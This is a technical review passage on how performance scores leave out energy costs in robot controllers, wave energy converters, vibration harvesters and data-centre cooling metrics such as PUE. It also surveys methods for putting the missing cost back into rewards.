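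The problem is worst when the robot is rewarded only for success. Seyde and colleagues changed several tasks in this way and added a penalty for action. Standard agents scored zero because they learned to avoid the penalty before they found the reward. Agents restricted to full effort solved the same tasks. They had no action with a lower penalty, so they kept exploring, but they also kept incurring the penalty for full effort after succeeding.

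Huang and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning to train a controller for the robot BRUCE with nine energy weights between 0.001 and 0.1. The low weights saved no energy, the high ones made the robot unstable and prone to frequent falls, and none gave a satisfactory balance. *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Issa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this sensitivity, in robots where a single neural network controls the whole movement, to that network having to choose the gait, carry it out and save energy all at once. Its method uses a separate, slower network to choose the gait and minimize the cost of transport.

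A robot can also lower the penalized quantity in unwanted ways. In early versions of Peri and colleagues' Go2 controller, one robot raised its body as high as it could, which reduced the torque in its legs but meant it needed short, rapid steps to keep up its speed. Another drove two legs and dragged the others. Both gaits lowered the sum of torques, but that sum doesn't include joint speed or the friction between the dragged feet and the floor.

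## How have energy harvesters and cooling systems scored well while wasting power?

Engineers left energy out of their scores long before they trained controllers by reinforcement learning. A machine that harvests energy from waves or vibrations produces power, so the power it spends on control should be easy to subtract from its output. Many analyses nevertheless maximise the output alone. In data centres, the usual efficiency score includes all the electricity, but it counts some of the electricity used for cooling as useful work.

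### Wave energy converters

A common type of wave energy converter is a buoy that rises and falls with the sea while a machine called the power take-off resists its motion and generates electricity. The buoy absorbs the most energy at resonance, when waves arrive at the same rate as it would bob on its own. Falcão and Henriques (2015) point out in *Effect of non-ideal power take-off efficiency on performance* that most buoys naturally bob faster than typical waves arrive, so they work away from resonance.

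Reactive control corrects for this. A motor pushes on the buoy with a force that cancels its inertia and the springiness from its buoyancy, so it moves as if the waves matched its rhythm. In theory, this lets the buoy absorb the most energy possible. But the motor has to drive the buoy during part of each wave and hold it back during the rest, so power flows both ways through the machine.

Suppose that, averaged over a wave, the buoy delivers 300 kW to the machine and the machine sends 200 kW back. The buoy then absorbs 100 kW from the sea, and with perfect conversion the grid receives all of it. If the machine is 80% efficient in each direction, the 300 kW becomes 240 kW of electricity, and sending 200 kW to the buoy takes 250 kW of electricity. The grid therefore supplies 10 kW, while the score based on absorbed power is still 100 kW. At 90% efficiency the grid would receive 48 kW, and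 the machine breaks even at about 82%.

Genest, Bonnefoy and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of non-ideal power take-off on the energy absorption*, calculated the effect for a simulated buoy 10 metres across. A damper generates electricity by resisting the motion, and a separate motor supplies the reactive force. Let P be the average power the damper absorbs, S the peak of the power that the motor sends back and forth, and η the efficiency of every conversion. On average the grid receives

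P_grid = ηP − (S/π)(1/η − η).

The factor 1/π appears because the motor's power follows a sine wave, whose positive half averages 1/π of the peak over a full cycle. With perfect conversion, the last term vanishes and a score based only on P is complete. Otherwise the loss depends on S, and Genest and colleagues cite an earlier finding that S can be more than ten times the average power. If S is ten times P, the grid receives 62% of P at an efficiency of 95% and 23% at 90%. At 80%, the grid instead supplies 63% of P.

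The best control law changes once these losses count. Let B measure how strongly the moving buoy sends out waves of its own, and let X measure how far its inertia and springiness are from cancelling each other at the rhythm of the waves. Without losses, the motor should cancel all of X and the damper setting should equal B. With losses, the motor should cancel only the share

κ = (1 − m² − 2mB/X) / (1 + m²), where m = (1/η² − 1)/π,

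or nothing at all if this is negative. The damper should also be stiffer, which reduces the buoy's motion and so the power that the motor has to send back and forth. The table applies the formulas of Genest and colleagues to a buoy for which X is ten times B, with an efficiency of 80%. The most power the buoy could absorb is set to 100.

| Control law | Share of X cancelled | Damper setting | Power absorbed | Power to the grid |
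|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without losses | 100% | B | 100 | −63 |
| Best with losses | 90% | 4.4 B | 58 | 30 |
| No reactive control | 0% | 10 B | 18 | 14 |

A designer who scores the three control laws on absorbed power will choose the only one that takes more electricity from the grid than it supplies. The law that allows for losses absorbs little more than half as much power as that one, but it delivers twice as much electricity as a buoy with no reactive control.

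In the simulations, cancelling all of X did worse than no reactive control once efficiency fell below 63%, even with the damper reset to allow for losses. Cancelling only part of X still helped down to about 50%. Genest and colleagues also estimated the average yearly output for sea conditions off the French island of Yeu. Reactive control raised it more than tenfold with perfect conversion, fourfold at 90% efficiency and twofold at 80%, which is typical of hydraulic machinery. The case without reactive control assumed perfect conversion throughout, which makes these gains look smaller, but the simulation put no limit on how far the buoy could move, which makes them look larger.

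According to *Optimising Reactive Control in Non-Ideal Efficiency Wave Energy Converters*, analytical work on buoys generally neglects efficiency. Designers may leave out the losses partly because including them makes the mathematics harder. The efficiency term jumps whenever the power changes direction, so the objective is no longer quadratic. *Spectral Control of Wave Energy Converters with Non-Ideal Power Take-off Systems* replaces the jump with a smooth curve so that fast methods still work.

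Neglecting power take-off losses can also distort comparisons between controllers. Pettersen's *Effect of non-ideal power take-off on the electric output power* compared two control strategies. With a perfect power take-off, one strategy had its greatest advantage in seas with a wide mix of wave frequencies. With a realistic power take-off, this pattern disappeared.

In some cases the omission does no harm. *An adaptive and energy-maximizing control of wave energy converters using extremum-seeking approach* (2020) tested a controller that adjusts its own settings to raise its score. The controller reached the same settings whether or not the score included reactive power, because reactive power averages zero over a wave. In a real machine, however, reactive power causes losses that do not average zero, so the score has to include them separately.

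Learned controllers can also be scored on mechanical power, as older ones were. *Skip Training for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Controller for Industrial Wave Energy Converters* (2022) defines generated power as the generator force times the speed of the mechanism, which is mechanical power before any conversion loss. It judges its baseline, the machine's default spring-and-damper controller, by the same measure. More recent design tools can use electrical power instead. *Development, Validation, and Benchmarking of a Multidisciplinary Semi-Analytical Model* (2026) optimises control at the generator's electrical terminals and can require the electrical power to stay positive.

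### Harvesters that retune themselves

Vibration harvesters work much like wave buoys but are far smaller. A weight on a spring sits inside a frame attached to a machine or a car, and the weight's motion generates electricity, often for a wireless sensor that needs less than a milliwatt. Output is highest when the vibration matches the natural frequency of the weight and spring, and it falls steeply on either side. A harvester could adjust its natural frequency to follow a changing vibration, but the adjustment takes power.

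Roundy and Zhang (2004), in *Toward self-tuning adaptive vibration based micro-generators*, examined whether tuning a vibration harvester can gain more power than it uses. They distinguish active tuning, in which an actuator has to stay on to hold the new frequency, from passive tuning, in which it makes a change and then switches off. A movable clamp that shortens the spring is an example of passive tuning. Their active actuator pushes in proportion to the displacement of the harvester's weight, so it behaves like an extra spring.

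The force of a spring is greatest when the weight is momentarily still, and zero when the weight moves fastest. The actuator therefore delivers power during one quarter of the cycle and receives it back during the next. Roundy and Zhang calculated the peak of this power, P_a, and compared it with P_out, the output after tuning:

P_a / P_out = |1 − (ω₁/ω₂)²| / (2ζ_e).

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the natural frequencies before and after tuning, and ζ_e measures how strongly the electrical load damps the motion. A typical harvester of this kind might have a ζ_e of 0.0125, in which case raising its frequency by 10% takes a peak power about seven times its output. They proved that the extra output is always less than P_a, whatever the weight, frequency or damping, and concluded that active tuning can never increase net power.

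They also built a harvester from a piezoelectric strip, which generates a voltage when it bends and stiffens or softens when a voltage is applied to it. One part of the strip harvested energy and another tuned the harvester.

| Vibration | Tuning | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 67 Hz (the strip's own frequency) | off | 180 µW |
| 64.5 Hz | off | 152 µW |
| 64.5 Hz | on | 262 µW |

The tuning took 440 µW. Roundy and Zhang report a rise in output of 82 µW and a net change of −358 µW, but these figures compare the tuned strip with the untuned one at a different vibration frequency. At the same frequency, the output rose by 110 µW and the net change was −330 µW. Either way, the extra output was at most a quarter of the tuning power. Their model had predicted a much smaller rise in output, and they do not know why the measurement was higher. The harvesting part may have collected some energy that the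 actuator put into the strip.

Zhu, Tudor and Beeby (2009), in *Strategies for increasing the operating frequency range of vibration energy harvesters*, rejected the proof because Roundy and Zhang had subtracted the actuator's peak power. The energy used over time depends on the average power, which is zero for an ideal actuator of this kind. Zhu and colleagues added that real actuators always use some power, and that the analysis doesn't cover the many tuning forces that don't depend on the weight's motion.

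A real actuator's power use lies between these two figures. The formula for the wave buoy's motor gives an estimate, because both devices send power back and forth. For the harvester above, with half of its damping due to the load, tuning raises the output by about 0.93 of P_out. An actuator that is 90% efficient in each direction loses about 0.47 of P_out on average, so tuning gives a net gain. At 80% efficiency it loses about 0.99 of P_out, which is more than tuning adds. An amplifier that cannot recover the returning power would use at least 2.2 times P_out. These estimates leave out the power needed to sense the vibration and compute the response. Roundy and Zhang's conclusion therefore holds for simple electronics but is not a physical limit.

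The reply also contains an accounting mistake. Zhu and colleagues list criteria for good tuning mechanisms, and one is that the mechanism use no more energy than the generator produces. The limit should be the extra energy that tuning brings. If tuning the piezoelectric strip had taken 200 µW, it would have met their criterion, because the tuned strip produced 262 µW. But only 62 µW would have been left, less than the 152 µW the same strip produced with the tuning off.

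Both papers recommend tuning that switches off after each adjustment, which gives a net energy gain if the new frequency remains useful for long enough. With 110 µW of extra output, a harvester would need about two and a half hours to recover the energy used for a one-joule adjustment. Active tuning has improved too. ASME's *MEMS Vibrational Micro Power Generation* describes a harvester from a French laboratory that widened its frequency range by up to 30% of its natural frequency, using less than 5 µW of tuning power. That figure is promising, but whether the tuning gives a net gain depends on the extra output.

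### A better score from warmer air

A data centre uses electricity for its computers and for everything that supports them, mainly cooling. The industry's standard score, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the total power divided by the power used by the computing equipment. A lower value is better, and 1 would mean no overhead. The average PUE fell from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.59 in 2020. The fans inside the servers count as computing equipment, although their job is cooling.

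Suppose a data centre draws 1300 kW, of which 1000 kW goes to the servers. Its PUE is 1300/1000, or 1.30. The operator lets the air get warmer to save cooling energy, which cuts the overhead from 300 to 240 kW. But the server fans speed up, raising the servers' draw to 1080 kW. The total is now 1320 kW and the PUE is 1320/1080, or 1.22. The score has improved although the site uses 20 kW more. Warmer air saves energy here only if the servers' power rises by less than 60 kW, or 6%.

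Some of the rise in server power comes from the chips, because hotter chips leak more current and draw more power for the same work. But fans matter more than their small share of the power suggests, because a fan's power grows with the cube of its speed, so a fan that spins 50% faster draws about 3.4 times as much.

Clement, Burdett and colleagues (2022), in *Is Hot IT a False Economy?*, measured the effect of warmer inlet air on six server configurations in a wind tunnel, with chassis from 2012 to 2017. They compared air at 20 to 23 °C with air at up to 30 °C. At the warmest settings, the servers generally used 2% to 6% more power for the same amount of computing, and some fans ran 25% to 50% faster. One model, certified for hotter air than the others, hardly responded to the temperature.

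They then used these measurements in a model of a large data centre in London and raised its air temperature from about 22 to about 28 °C. With direct-expansion cooling, in which refrigerant cools the air directly, the extra server power often cancelled the saving on cooling. With chillers, which cool the air using chilled water, total power use always fell. The type of cooling mattered far more than the temperature. Among the 24 cities they modelled elsewhere, the most wasteful site with chillers used less energy (19.5 GWh a year) than the most efficient one with direct expansion (28.1 GWh).

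The reversal had been known for more than a decade. Miller (2009), in *Raise the Temperature, Fight the Fans*, reported case studies from a conference showing that faster server fans wiped out the gains from a warmer room. In tests by Dell and the equipment maker APC, cooling energy fell as the inlet air warmed, but server power began to rise at about 24 °C. *Experimental Analysis of Server Fan Control Strategies*, another wind-tunnel study, confirmed that total power can be higher when PUE is lower.

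Some published examples show a larger effect than the measurements support. ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, a US government guide, gives an example in which an operator raises the inlet temperature from about 26 to 29 °C. Cooling energy falls by 10% but server energy rises by 20%, so the total rises by 8%. Those percentages imply that the PUE improves from 1.67 to 1.50. But the example is only an illustration, and its 20% rise in server energy is more than three times the largest typical increase that Clement and colleagues measured.

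Warmer air does save energy at many sites. *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025), a study of computing for the ATLAS particle physics experiment, found that a 10% higher cooling set point could save 15% of the energy with no loss of computing throughput. DatacenterDynamics reports that Intel ran 450 servers for ten months in 2008 without external cooling, at up to 33 °C, and saw no ill effects. PUE would have improved in these cases too, so an operator can't tell from the score alone whether a change has saved energy.

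### Moving the line between cooling and computing

The trouble with PUE is where it draws the energy boundary. *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar* (Patterson, Poole and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with three data centres that do identical work. One moves air with building fans and server fans, one with server fans only, and one with building fans only. The site with only server fans is likely to have the lowest PUE, because all its fan power counts as computing, and the site with only building fans will have the highest. These PUE rankings don't show which site uses the least energy.

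PUE can also penalise a real improvement. In another of their examples, two data centres each run 10,000 servers and spend 1.99 MW on cooling and other overhead. One site's servers have cheap fans and power supplies, and the other's have efficient ones.

| | Cheap components | Efficient components |
|---|---|---|
| Server power | 3.31 MW | 2.67 MW |
| Total power | 5.30 MW | 4.66 MW |
| PUE | 1.60 | 1.74 |
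| TUE | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The efficient site draws 12% less power but has the worse PUE. Consolidating work onto fewer servers also reduces power use while worsening PUE. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026), a critique of European regulation, includes this among its criticisms of PUE.

The last row is total-power usage effectiveness, a metric that Patterson and colleagues propose. It divides the site's total power by the power that reaches the computing components, such as processors and memory, so fans and electrical losses inside the servers count as overhead. It equals PUE times a similar ratio for the servers alone, which they call ITUE.

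Patterson and colleagues calculated the TUE of Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The building's PUE was 1.25 and Jaguar's ITUE was 1.49, giving a TUE of 1.86, so about 54% of the electricity reached the computing components. This result is partly an estimate. Nobody could measure power inside Jaguar's circuit boards, so they used published data on other supercomputers to infer an efficiency of 84% for the last stages of conversion.

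In the warmer-room example, TUE corrects the score if fans cause the increase in server power. Suppose 900 of the original 1000 kW reached the computing components. TUE then rises from 1.44 to 1.47 as total power rises. But if the extra 80 kW were leakage inside the processors, the computing components would draw 980 kW and TUE would fall to 1.35. TUE would then have the same fault at the level of the chip that it corrects at the level of the server. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that installing more efficient processors makes TUE worse.

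A score based on useful work per unit of energy would avoid both faults, and they call this the better metric. But useful work is hard to define for computers that do many different jobs. For a single site with a steady workload, an operator can avoid the problem by comparing total power before and after a change.

### Liquid cooling

Many AI data centres now cool their chips with liquid, which largely removes the need for server fans, but the chips still leak current. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modelled such systems in 57 cities, with water entering the racks at 20 to 50 °C. Warmer water can shed its heat to the outside air without a chiller for more of the year, so the cooling part of PUE falls as the water temperature rises, until chillers are no longer needed. They also included the extra power that hot chips draw, using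 measurements of chips training machine learning models.

With evaporative cooling towers, the site's total energy use was lowest with water at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. In both cities, the cooling part of PUE kept improving at higher water temperatures. The best temperature is lower in San Francisco because outside air there can do most of the cooling even when the water is fairly cold. Warming the water further saves little cooling energy, and the extra chip power outweighs the saving.

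PUE also leaves out water. In the model, cooling towers evaporated between 0.38 and 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour. At the median of 1.2 litres, cooling servers that draw a gigawatt would evaporate about 1.2 million litres an hour. Dry coolers, which use no water, had a better PUE than the towers in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and water temperature. In the rest, a designer who looked only at PUE would choose the towers, even where water is scarce.

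### Learned controllers for cooling

Neural networks now choose some of these settings. In 2016 Google reported that networks built by DeepMind, its AI subsidiary, had cut the energy used to cool one of its data centres by 40%, compared with the same site when the system was off. The networks learned to predict the site's future PUE, so the score counted and left out the same kinds of energy use as in the warmer room.

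Google put the 40% saving at 15% of all overhead, because overhead also includes electrical losses. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, that would be about 1.6% of total power. A 2% rise in server power, the low end of the range that Clement and colleagues measured, would cancel the saving, yet PUE would improve slightly more than if server power had stayed the same. Google's saving may have been real, since server power may not have risen at all, but only the site's total power, measured at an equal computing load and in similar weather, could confirm it.

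In 2022 Google and DeepMind, working with the building equipment company Trane, reported that a learned controller had used about 9% and 13% less energy in live tests at two commercial sites than the usual rule-based control, a more demanding baseline than no control. As with data centres, it matters which equipment the reward covers. Warmer chilled water saves power at the chiller, but fans elsewhere in the building may have to move more air to deliver the same cooling. A reward that covers only the cooling plant would omit the fans' extra power.

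Energy totals for data centres can leave out fans for a different reason. *ETCInfer* (2026), a system that coordinates cooling with the scheduling of AI work, notes that engineers often ignore the fans on servers and chips because each draws only a few watts, and assume that they always run at full speed. If they do, warmer air can't raise their power, so leaving them out doesn't change which temperature is best. If the fans vary their speed, as they did in the wind tunnel, leaving them out favors warmer air.

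The choice of reward would matter most for a liquid-cooled site in a mild climate. In the San Francisco case that Zhang, Masanet and Wang modelled, a controller rewarded for low PUE would keep warming the water past 21 °C and raise total energy use, while one rewarded for low total energy would stop there. They expect that better cooling inside future chips could keep chip power steady as the water warms, and then both rewards would favor the same temperature.

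## How can the missing cost be put back?

Rewarding a cooling controller for low total energy works because everything in the total is electricity. Including energy in the score is harder when the benefit is measured in different units, as when a robot spends joules to stay upright. Designers then usually choose a weight for energy or set a limit on it. One recent method avoids both by treating saving energy as a lower priority than the task.

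### Subtracting power from power

The repaired reward for the pump is the pump power saved minus the actuation power, P₀ − P − A, with no weight to tune. P₀ is the same for every controller, so an error in it doesn't change which controller ranks first, but it can change whether that controller seems to beat no control. Xia et al. and Zhang et al. both trained agents on rewards of this form.

The sum has to include the actual actuation power. Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction*, point out that some flow studies estimate it from the speed of the jets alone. In their simulated channel, the jets' kinetic energy was only 4% of the power the wall delivered, and the rest was work against pressure. They warn that a controller whose jets run at their limits can raise total power above the uncontrolled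 level while the drag and the speed-based estimate both still indicate a saving.

Even a correct energy sum can produce a useless controller. When Cavallazzi and colleagues rewarded net energy saving alone, the search settled on a strong travelling wave along the wall, a solution they say "scores well and controls nothing". Its wavelength matched the length of the simulated box rather than the size of the eddies near the wall. Simulated channels repeat end to end, so the box length has no counterpart in a real pipe.

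They therefore trained on a score equal to the drag reduction minus penalties for large commands, for a nonzero average, and for commands that changed abruptly over time or between neighbouring patches of wall. Another reason they gave for not training on the full energy sum was that wall power is a single number for the whole wall and responds only weakly to any one patch. They used the energy sum afterwards to judge the result. Refining an existing controller with the training score raised its drag reduction from 19.0% to 25.7%, compared with 22.5% for opposition control, and the wall used only 0.23% as much power as the pump. They also passed over the highest-scoring candidate for one with almost the same score and less than half the penalty.

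### Choosing a weight and publishing the curve

Subtracting the energy doesn't work when the benefit is in different units, such as a smaller tracking error. A weight can convert between error and watts, but no measurement gives the right weight. Designers can instead plot performance against energy for many weights, as Kwakernaak and Sivan suggest for the regulator, and discard any controller that another one beats on both. The remaining controllers form a trade-off curve, like the one in the earlier table for the linear regulator. Readers who disagree about how much energy use should count can each find their own best controller on the curve.

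Chatzimanolakis and colleagues published a plot of this kind for their cylinder. A sweep takes a lot of computing. Peri and colleagues needed 90 training runs to try five weights on each of six simulated tasks, with three runs per weight. The sweep also has to be run on the system of interest, because the ranking of the weights can change from one system to another. In the sweep by Sonoda and colleagues, the two heaviest penalties swapped ranks between the small training channel and the full-sized one.

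A sweep over energy penalties can miss good controllers. Suppose a robot can stand (0 points, 0 joules), walk (4 points, 5 joules) or run (10 points, 10 joules). Running scores best when the penalty is below one point per joule, and standing scores best when it is above that. Walking never scores best, although an owner with only 5 joules available would want it.

### Setting a limit and letting the price adjust

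An owner with a fixed amount of energy can state it as a constraint: get the best task reward while average power stays at or below a budget d. A common way to train for this is to keep a penalty but let the program adjust its weight, which engineers call a multiplier and write as λ. After each round of training,

λ ← λ + η (P − d),

where P is the average power in that round and η is a small step size. If the budget is 100 W, η is 0.001 per watt and the controller draws 150 W, then λ rises by 0.05 and energy becomes more expensive. If the controller draws 90 W, λ falls by 0.01. It never goes below zero. In theory λ settles at the price at which the controller just meets its budget.

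Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on three simulated underwater vehicles and four tasks. They calculated electrical power from a fit to the thrusters' data sheet, in which power rises faster than thrust and is higher in reverse. They compared the budget with two rewards, one with no energy term and one with a fixed-weight bonus for small commands. The table gives average thruster power and success rate for four of the twelve cases. The BlueROV-Heavy has eight thrusters, and the HAUV is a hybrid that can also fly.

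| Vehicle and task | No energy term | Bonus for small commands | Power budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAUV, holding position | 1908 W, 71% | 2029 W, 18% | 751 W, 56% |
| HAUV, spiral | 2378 W, 99% | 2105 W, 97% | 834 W, 100% |
| BlueROV-Heavy, figure of eight | 1893 W, 100% | 2165 W, 100% | 1448 W, 100% |
| BlueROV-Heavy, spiral | 1912 W, 99% | 2243 W, 100% | 1645 W, 100% |

The budgeted controller drew the least power in all twelve cases, between 14% and 65% less than the controller with no energy term. The fixed bonus raised power use in six of the twelve. The budget clearly hurt task performance in one case, where the HAUV held its position less often.

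Wang and colleagues credit the adjustable penalty, but their comparison also changes what is measured, since the budget applies to watts while the bonus depends on the size of the commands. The bonus also shrinks exponentially as commands grow. If commands run from −1 to 1 and all eight thrusters are at full strength, a slight reduction earns only about a seventeenth of what it would earn near zero. They did not try a fixed penalty on measured watts, which might have done much better. Their error margins come from repeated tests of the trained controllers, not from repeated training, and all the tests were in simulation.

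Someone still has to choose the energy budget. Huang and colleagues chose one for the small humanoid BRUCE by trial. A controller trained without a limit used about 100 joules in a 24-second run, so they tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose 60, an average of 2.5 W. In a finer search, a limit of 50 joules also gave stable walking. They still had to search, as they would have with reward weights, but a budget in joules has a physical meaning, and the unlimited controller's energy use gave them a starting point. The step size η mattered little, since values a hundredfold apart led to about the same energy use. On the physical robot, the motors averaged 1.7 W, within the limit.

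Adjusting the weight on the energy penalty does not make new behavior possible, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because at any moment it is still a weighted penalty. With the robot that can stand, walk or run, the weight would rise until running scored worse than standing, and the robot would stand. The weight would then fall, and the robot would run again. It might run half the time, which uses 5 joules and earns 5 points on average, more points than walking.

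Limiting a robot's average energy use does not prevent its battery from running out halfway through a task. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a study of mobile phone base stations with energy budgets, uses multipliers during training and adds a hard limit in operation, which forces a station to stay off when its remaining budget can't cover another step. The limit is disabled during training so that the learner can exceed its budget and learn from the result.

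### A cap that comes with a guarantee

We can state exactly what a hard cap guarantees for Osei's cleaning robot. The robot's score is the number of cells that read as clean, and it can exploit this by covering dirt or by keeping what it picks up. Before training anything, Osei wrote one program that covered all the dirt and one that cleaned honestly, and ran both on 20 random layouts. The covering program had an average sensor score of 24.0 and made no deliveries, while the honest program averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries.

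A short proof shows that the rise in the score equals deliveries plus cost. Each patch of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view adds one point to the score. By the end of the episode, the robot has delivered the patch, has covered it, or is still carrying it. A delivery adds one to the true objective, and the other two outcomes each add one to the cost. The robot can carry only one load, so no patch counts twice.

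The identity also shows what the size of the penalty does. With weight λ on the cost, the penalized score is

(deliveries + cost) − λ × cost = deliveries + (1 − λ) × cost.

At a weight of 1, this is exactly the true objective, although the robot never observes deliveries directly. At weights below 1, the robot still gains reward by covering dirt. Osei used a fixed weight of 2, so the robot lost a point for each patch it covered, and after training it covered nothing.

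The accounts also show errors in the paper's description. Osei describes the final robot as free of both exploits, although it ended the run with a load still on board. The figures for the unpenalized robot are inconsistent too. Its score rose by 2 according to the accounts, but the grid starts with 20 clean cells and the final reading was 23. If the robot picked up a third patch and kept it, that would explain the difference.

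The guarantee follows by rearranging the identity. If the cost in an episode can never exceed K, then

deliveries ≥ rise in the score − K

in every episode, instead of only on average. With K = 1, a score that rises by 3 proves at least two deliveries. Osei suggests enforcing the cap by ending the episode or blocking actions, but did not train a robot this way. Blocking the cover action would be enough for K = 1, because the only cost left is a single undelivered load. Getting to zero is harder, since the robot would also have to avoid picking up dirt that it can't deliver in time.

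For a pump, the same inequality holds if the actuators physically can't draw more than K watts, but it is only as accurate as the meter. Other parts of the result may not carry over. Osei trained and tested on one fixed map and knew both exploits before writing the cost, whereas designers of real systems seldom have a complete list of the ways a score can rise without any benefit. The identity would also need a new proof if the robot could carry several loads, or if one action could both help and harm the true objective.

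### Ranking energy below the task

Peri and colleagues' method, PEGrad (short for "projecting energy gradients"), needs neither a price nor a budget. Training changes a neural network in small steps. At each step, PEGrad computes one update that would improve the task reward, g_R, and another that would save energy, g_E. It then removes from the energy update everything that lies along the direction of the task update:

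g_E⊥ = g_E − (g_R · g_E / g_R · g_R) g_R.

In a network with two adjustable numbers, a task update of (1, 0) and an energy update of (−0.5, 1) add up to (0.5, 1), which undoes half of the progress on the task. PEGrad changes the energy update to (0, 1), so the total is (1, 1). The new energy update is at right angles to the task update, so a small step along it saves energy and leaves the task reward almost unchanged. If the new energy update is longer than the task update, PEGrad shortens it to the same length.

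The formula removes the overlap even when saving energy would help the task. Peri and colleagues also tested a variant, adapted from an older method, that removes the overlap only when the two updates conflict and has no limit on length. On all four humanoid tasks, this variant cut energy use so much that the robot hardly used its motors and fell over. They suspect the missing length limit was the cause.

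PEGrad produced the 64% cut in torque on simulated robots. On four of the six tasks with the simulated dog and four-legged robot, it did better than the trade-off curve from the sweep of weights. The table gives the battery current of the real Unitree Go2.

| | Factory controller | Tuned torque penalty | PEGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 4.03 | 2.39 | 2.53 |
| Walking, rubber mat | 6.46 | 7.04 | 5.65 |
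| Walking, concrete | 5.43 | 6.91 | 5.21 |
| Walking, grass | 4.88 | 4.67 | 4.31 |

The paper labels these figures as milliamps, but they are almost certainly amperes, since a walking robot that drew 7 milliamps would use a fraction of a watt. On the mat, PEGrad drew about 20% less current than the tuned penalty when walking and slightly more when standing. The outdoor figures are weaker evidence because they are averages of two trials. The trained robots also sometimes walked more slowly than commanded, which can lower the current without lowering the energy used per metre.

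Ranking energy second is right only if the task matters more than the energy used. If the pump's designer made raw saving the task, PEGrad would cut actuation power only in ways that didn't reduce the raw saving. It would not give up any of the strong control's 300 W saving, even to avoid using 350 W for actuation. For the pump, it is better to subtract actuation power from the raw saving.

### Checks for a published controller

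Readers of a published result can't retrain the controller, but they can look for measurements of the same system's performance under the same conditions with the controller off. Measurements of a simple alternative controller are also useful. Without the factory controller in the table above, readers wouldn't know that the tuned penalty had increased the energy needed to walk on concrete.

Test conditions should also differ from those in training. Cavallazzi and colleagues scored candidates over less than twice the time a large eddy takes to turn over, then tested the chosen one for about 17 times as long. They describe an earlier study in which Fukagata and colleagues optimised a flexible wall that cut drag by about 8% in a small simulated box. The same wall increased drag in a box twice as long.

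An independent meter on the actuators, like the one on Zhang and colleagues' flap motors, matters most when the reward's power term comes from a formula, because the agent may have learned to exploit whatever the formula leaves out. In a simulation, researchers can calculate the pressure work from the flow. They should also state whether they subtract the work the fluid does on the wall. Cavallazzi and colleagues subtract it, but Tonti and Vinuesa don't.

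Papers should report raw saving, net saving and gain together, along with the actuation power. Any two of the first three figures determine the other in principle, but rounding can make it impossible to recover. For Tonti and Vinuesa's best agent, the raw and net savings both round to 34%, so its gain of 80 cannot be calculated from them. Papers should also state the denominators. In a table, Zhang and colleagues give flap power as 15.8% of the aerodynamic power saved, but in the text they describe it as a share of the net energy saved. The gain is 6.3 by the first definition and 7.3 by the second. The difference hardly matters here because the net saving is about 3.1% of the drag power either way.

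### Costs that have no price in watts

A reward that includes energy does not automatically include wear, noise or the risk of falling. An owner who knows what a thruster costs and how long it lasts can price wear and electricity in money and add them. Noise and instability are harder to price. Saving energy sometimes reduces these problems too, and in ten of the twelve underwater cases the budgeted controller gave the smoothest commands.

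But penalizing energy use can also make things worse. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) used a penalty on mechanical power when they trained a simulated Go2 to cross rough ground. They treated limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities as constraints, and a violation in training reduced the reward for that step and all later steps. The table shows the results of removing one part at a time. The violation rate is the share of time steps on which the worst joint broke its worst limit.

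| | Cost of transport on flat ground | Violation rate | Terrain level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy penalty and limits | 0.28 | 0.5% | 3.1 |
| Limits only | 1.18 | 0.9% | 3.7 |
| Energy penalty only | 1.53 | 53% | 2.5 |

Without the limits, the robot exploited the simulator with movements that would destroy any real motor. It also used more energy per metre than the robot with no energy penalty. Even with the limits in place, the penalty lowered the level of terrain difficulty that the robot reached.

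Too large an energy penalty leads to inaction, as with the robots that stand still. *Policy-DRIFT* (2026), a study of drag reduction in a turbulent channel, attributes a loss of performance to an energy penalty that entered every training update and pushed the agent to act less everywhere. One precaution is to raise the penalty gradually, as Kordos and colleagues did over 12,000 rounds of training, so that the robot learns to walk before the penalty becomes large.

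A designer could give each remaining cost its own limit, in its own unit. Huang and colleagues tried this with the robot BRUCE. They already had limits on energy and symmetry, and they added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance. With all five, the simulated robot's runs ended much sooner, and none of the algorithms they tried met the self-collision limit. With the energy limit alone, the robot walked unnaturally, so they kept the limits on both energy and symmetry. Designers sometimes learn of a missing cost only from a trained controller. Jia and Xu had to rewrite their reward after their agent kept its jets at the limit.
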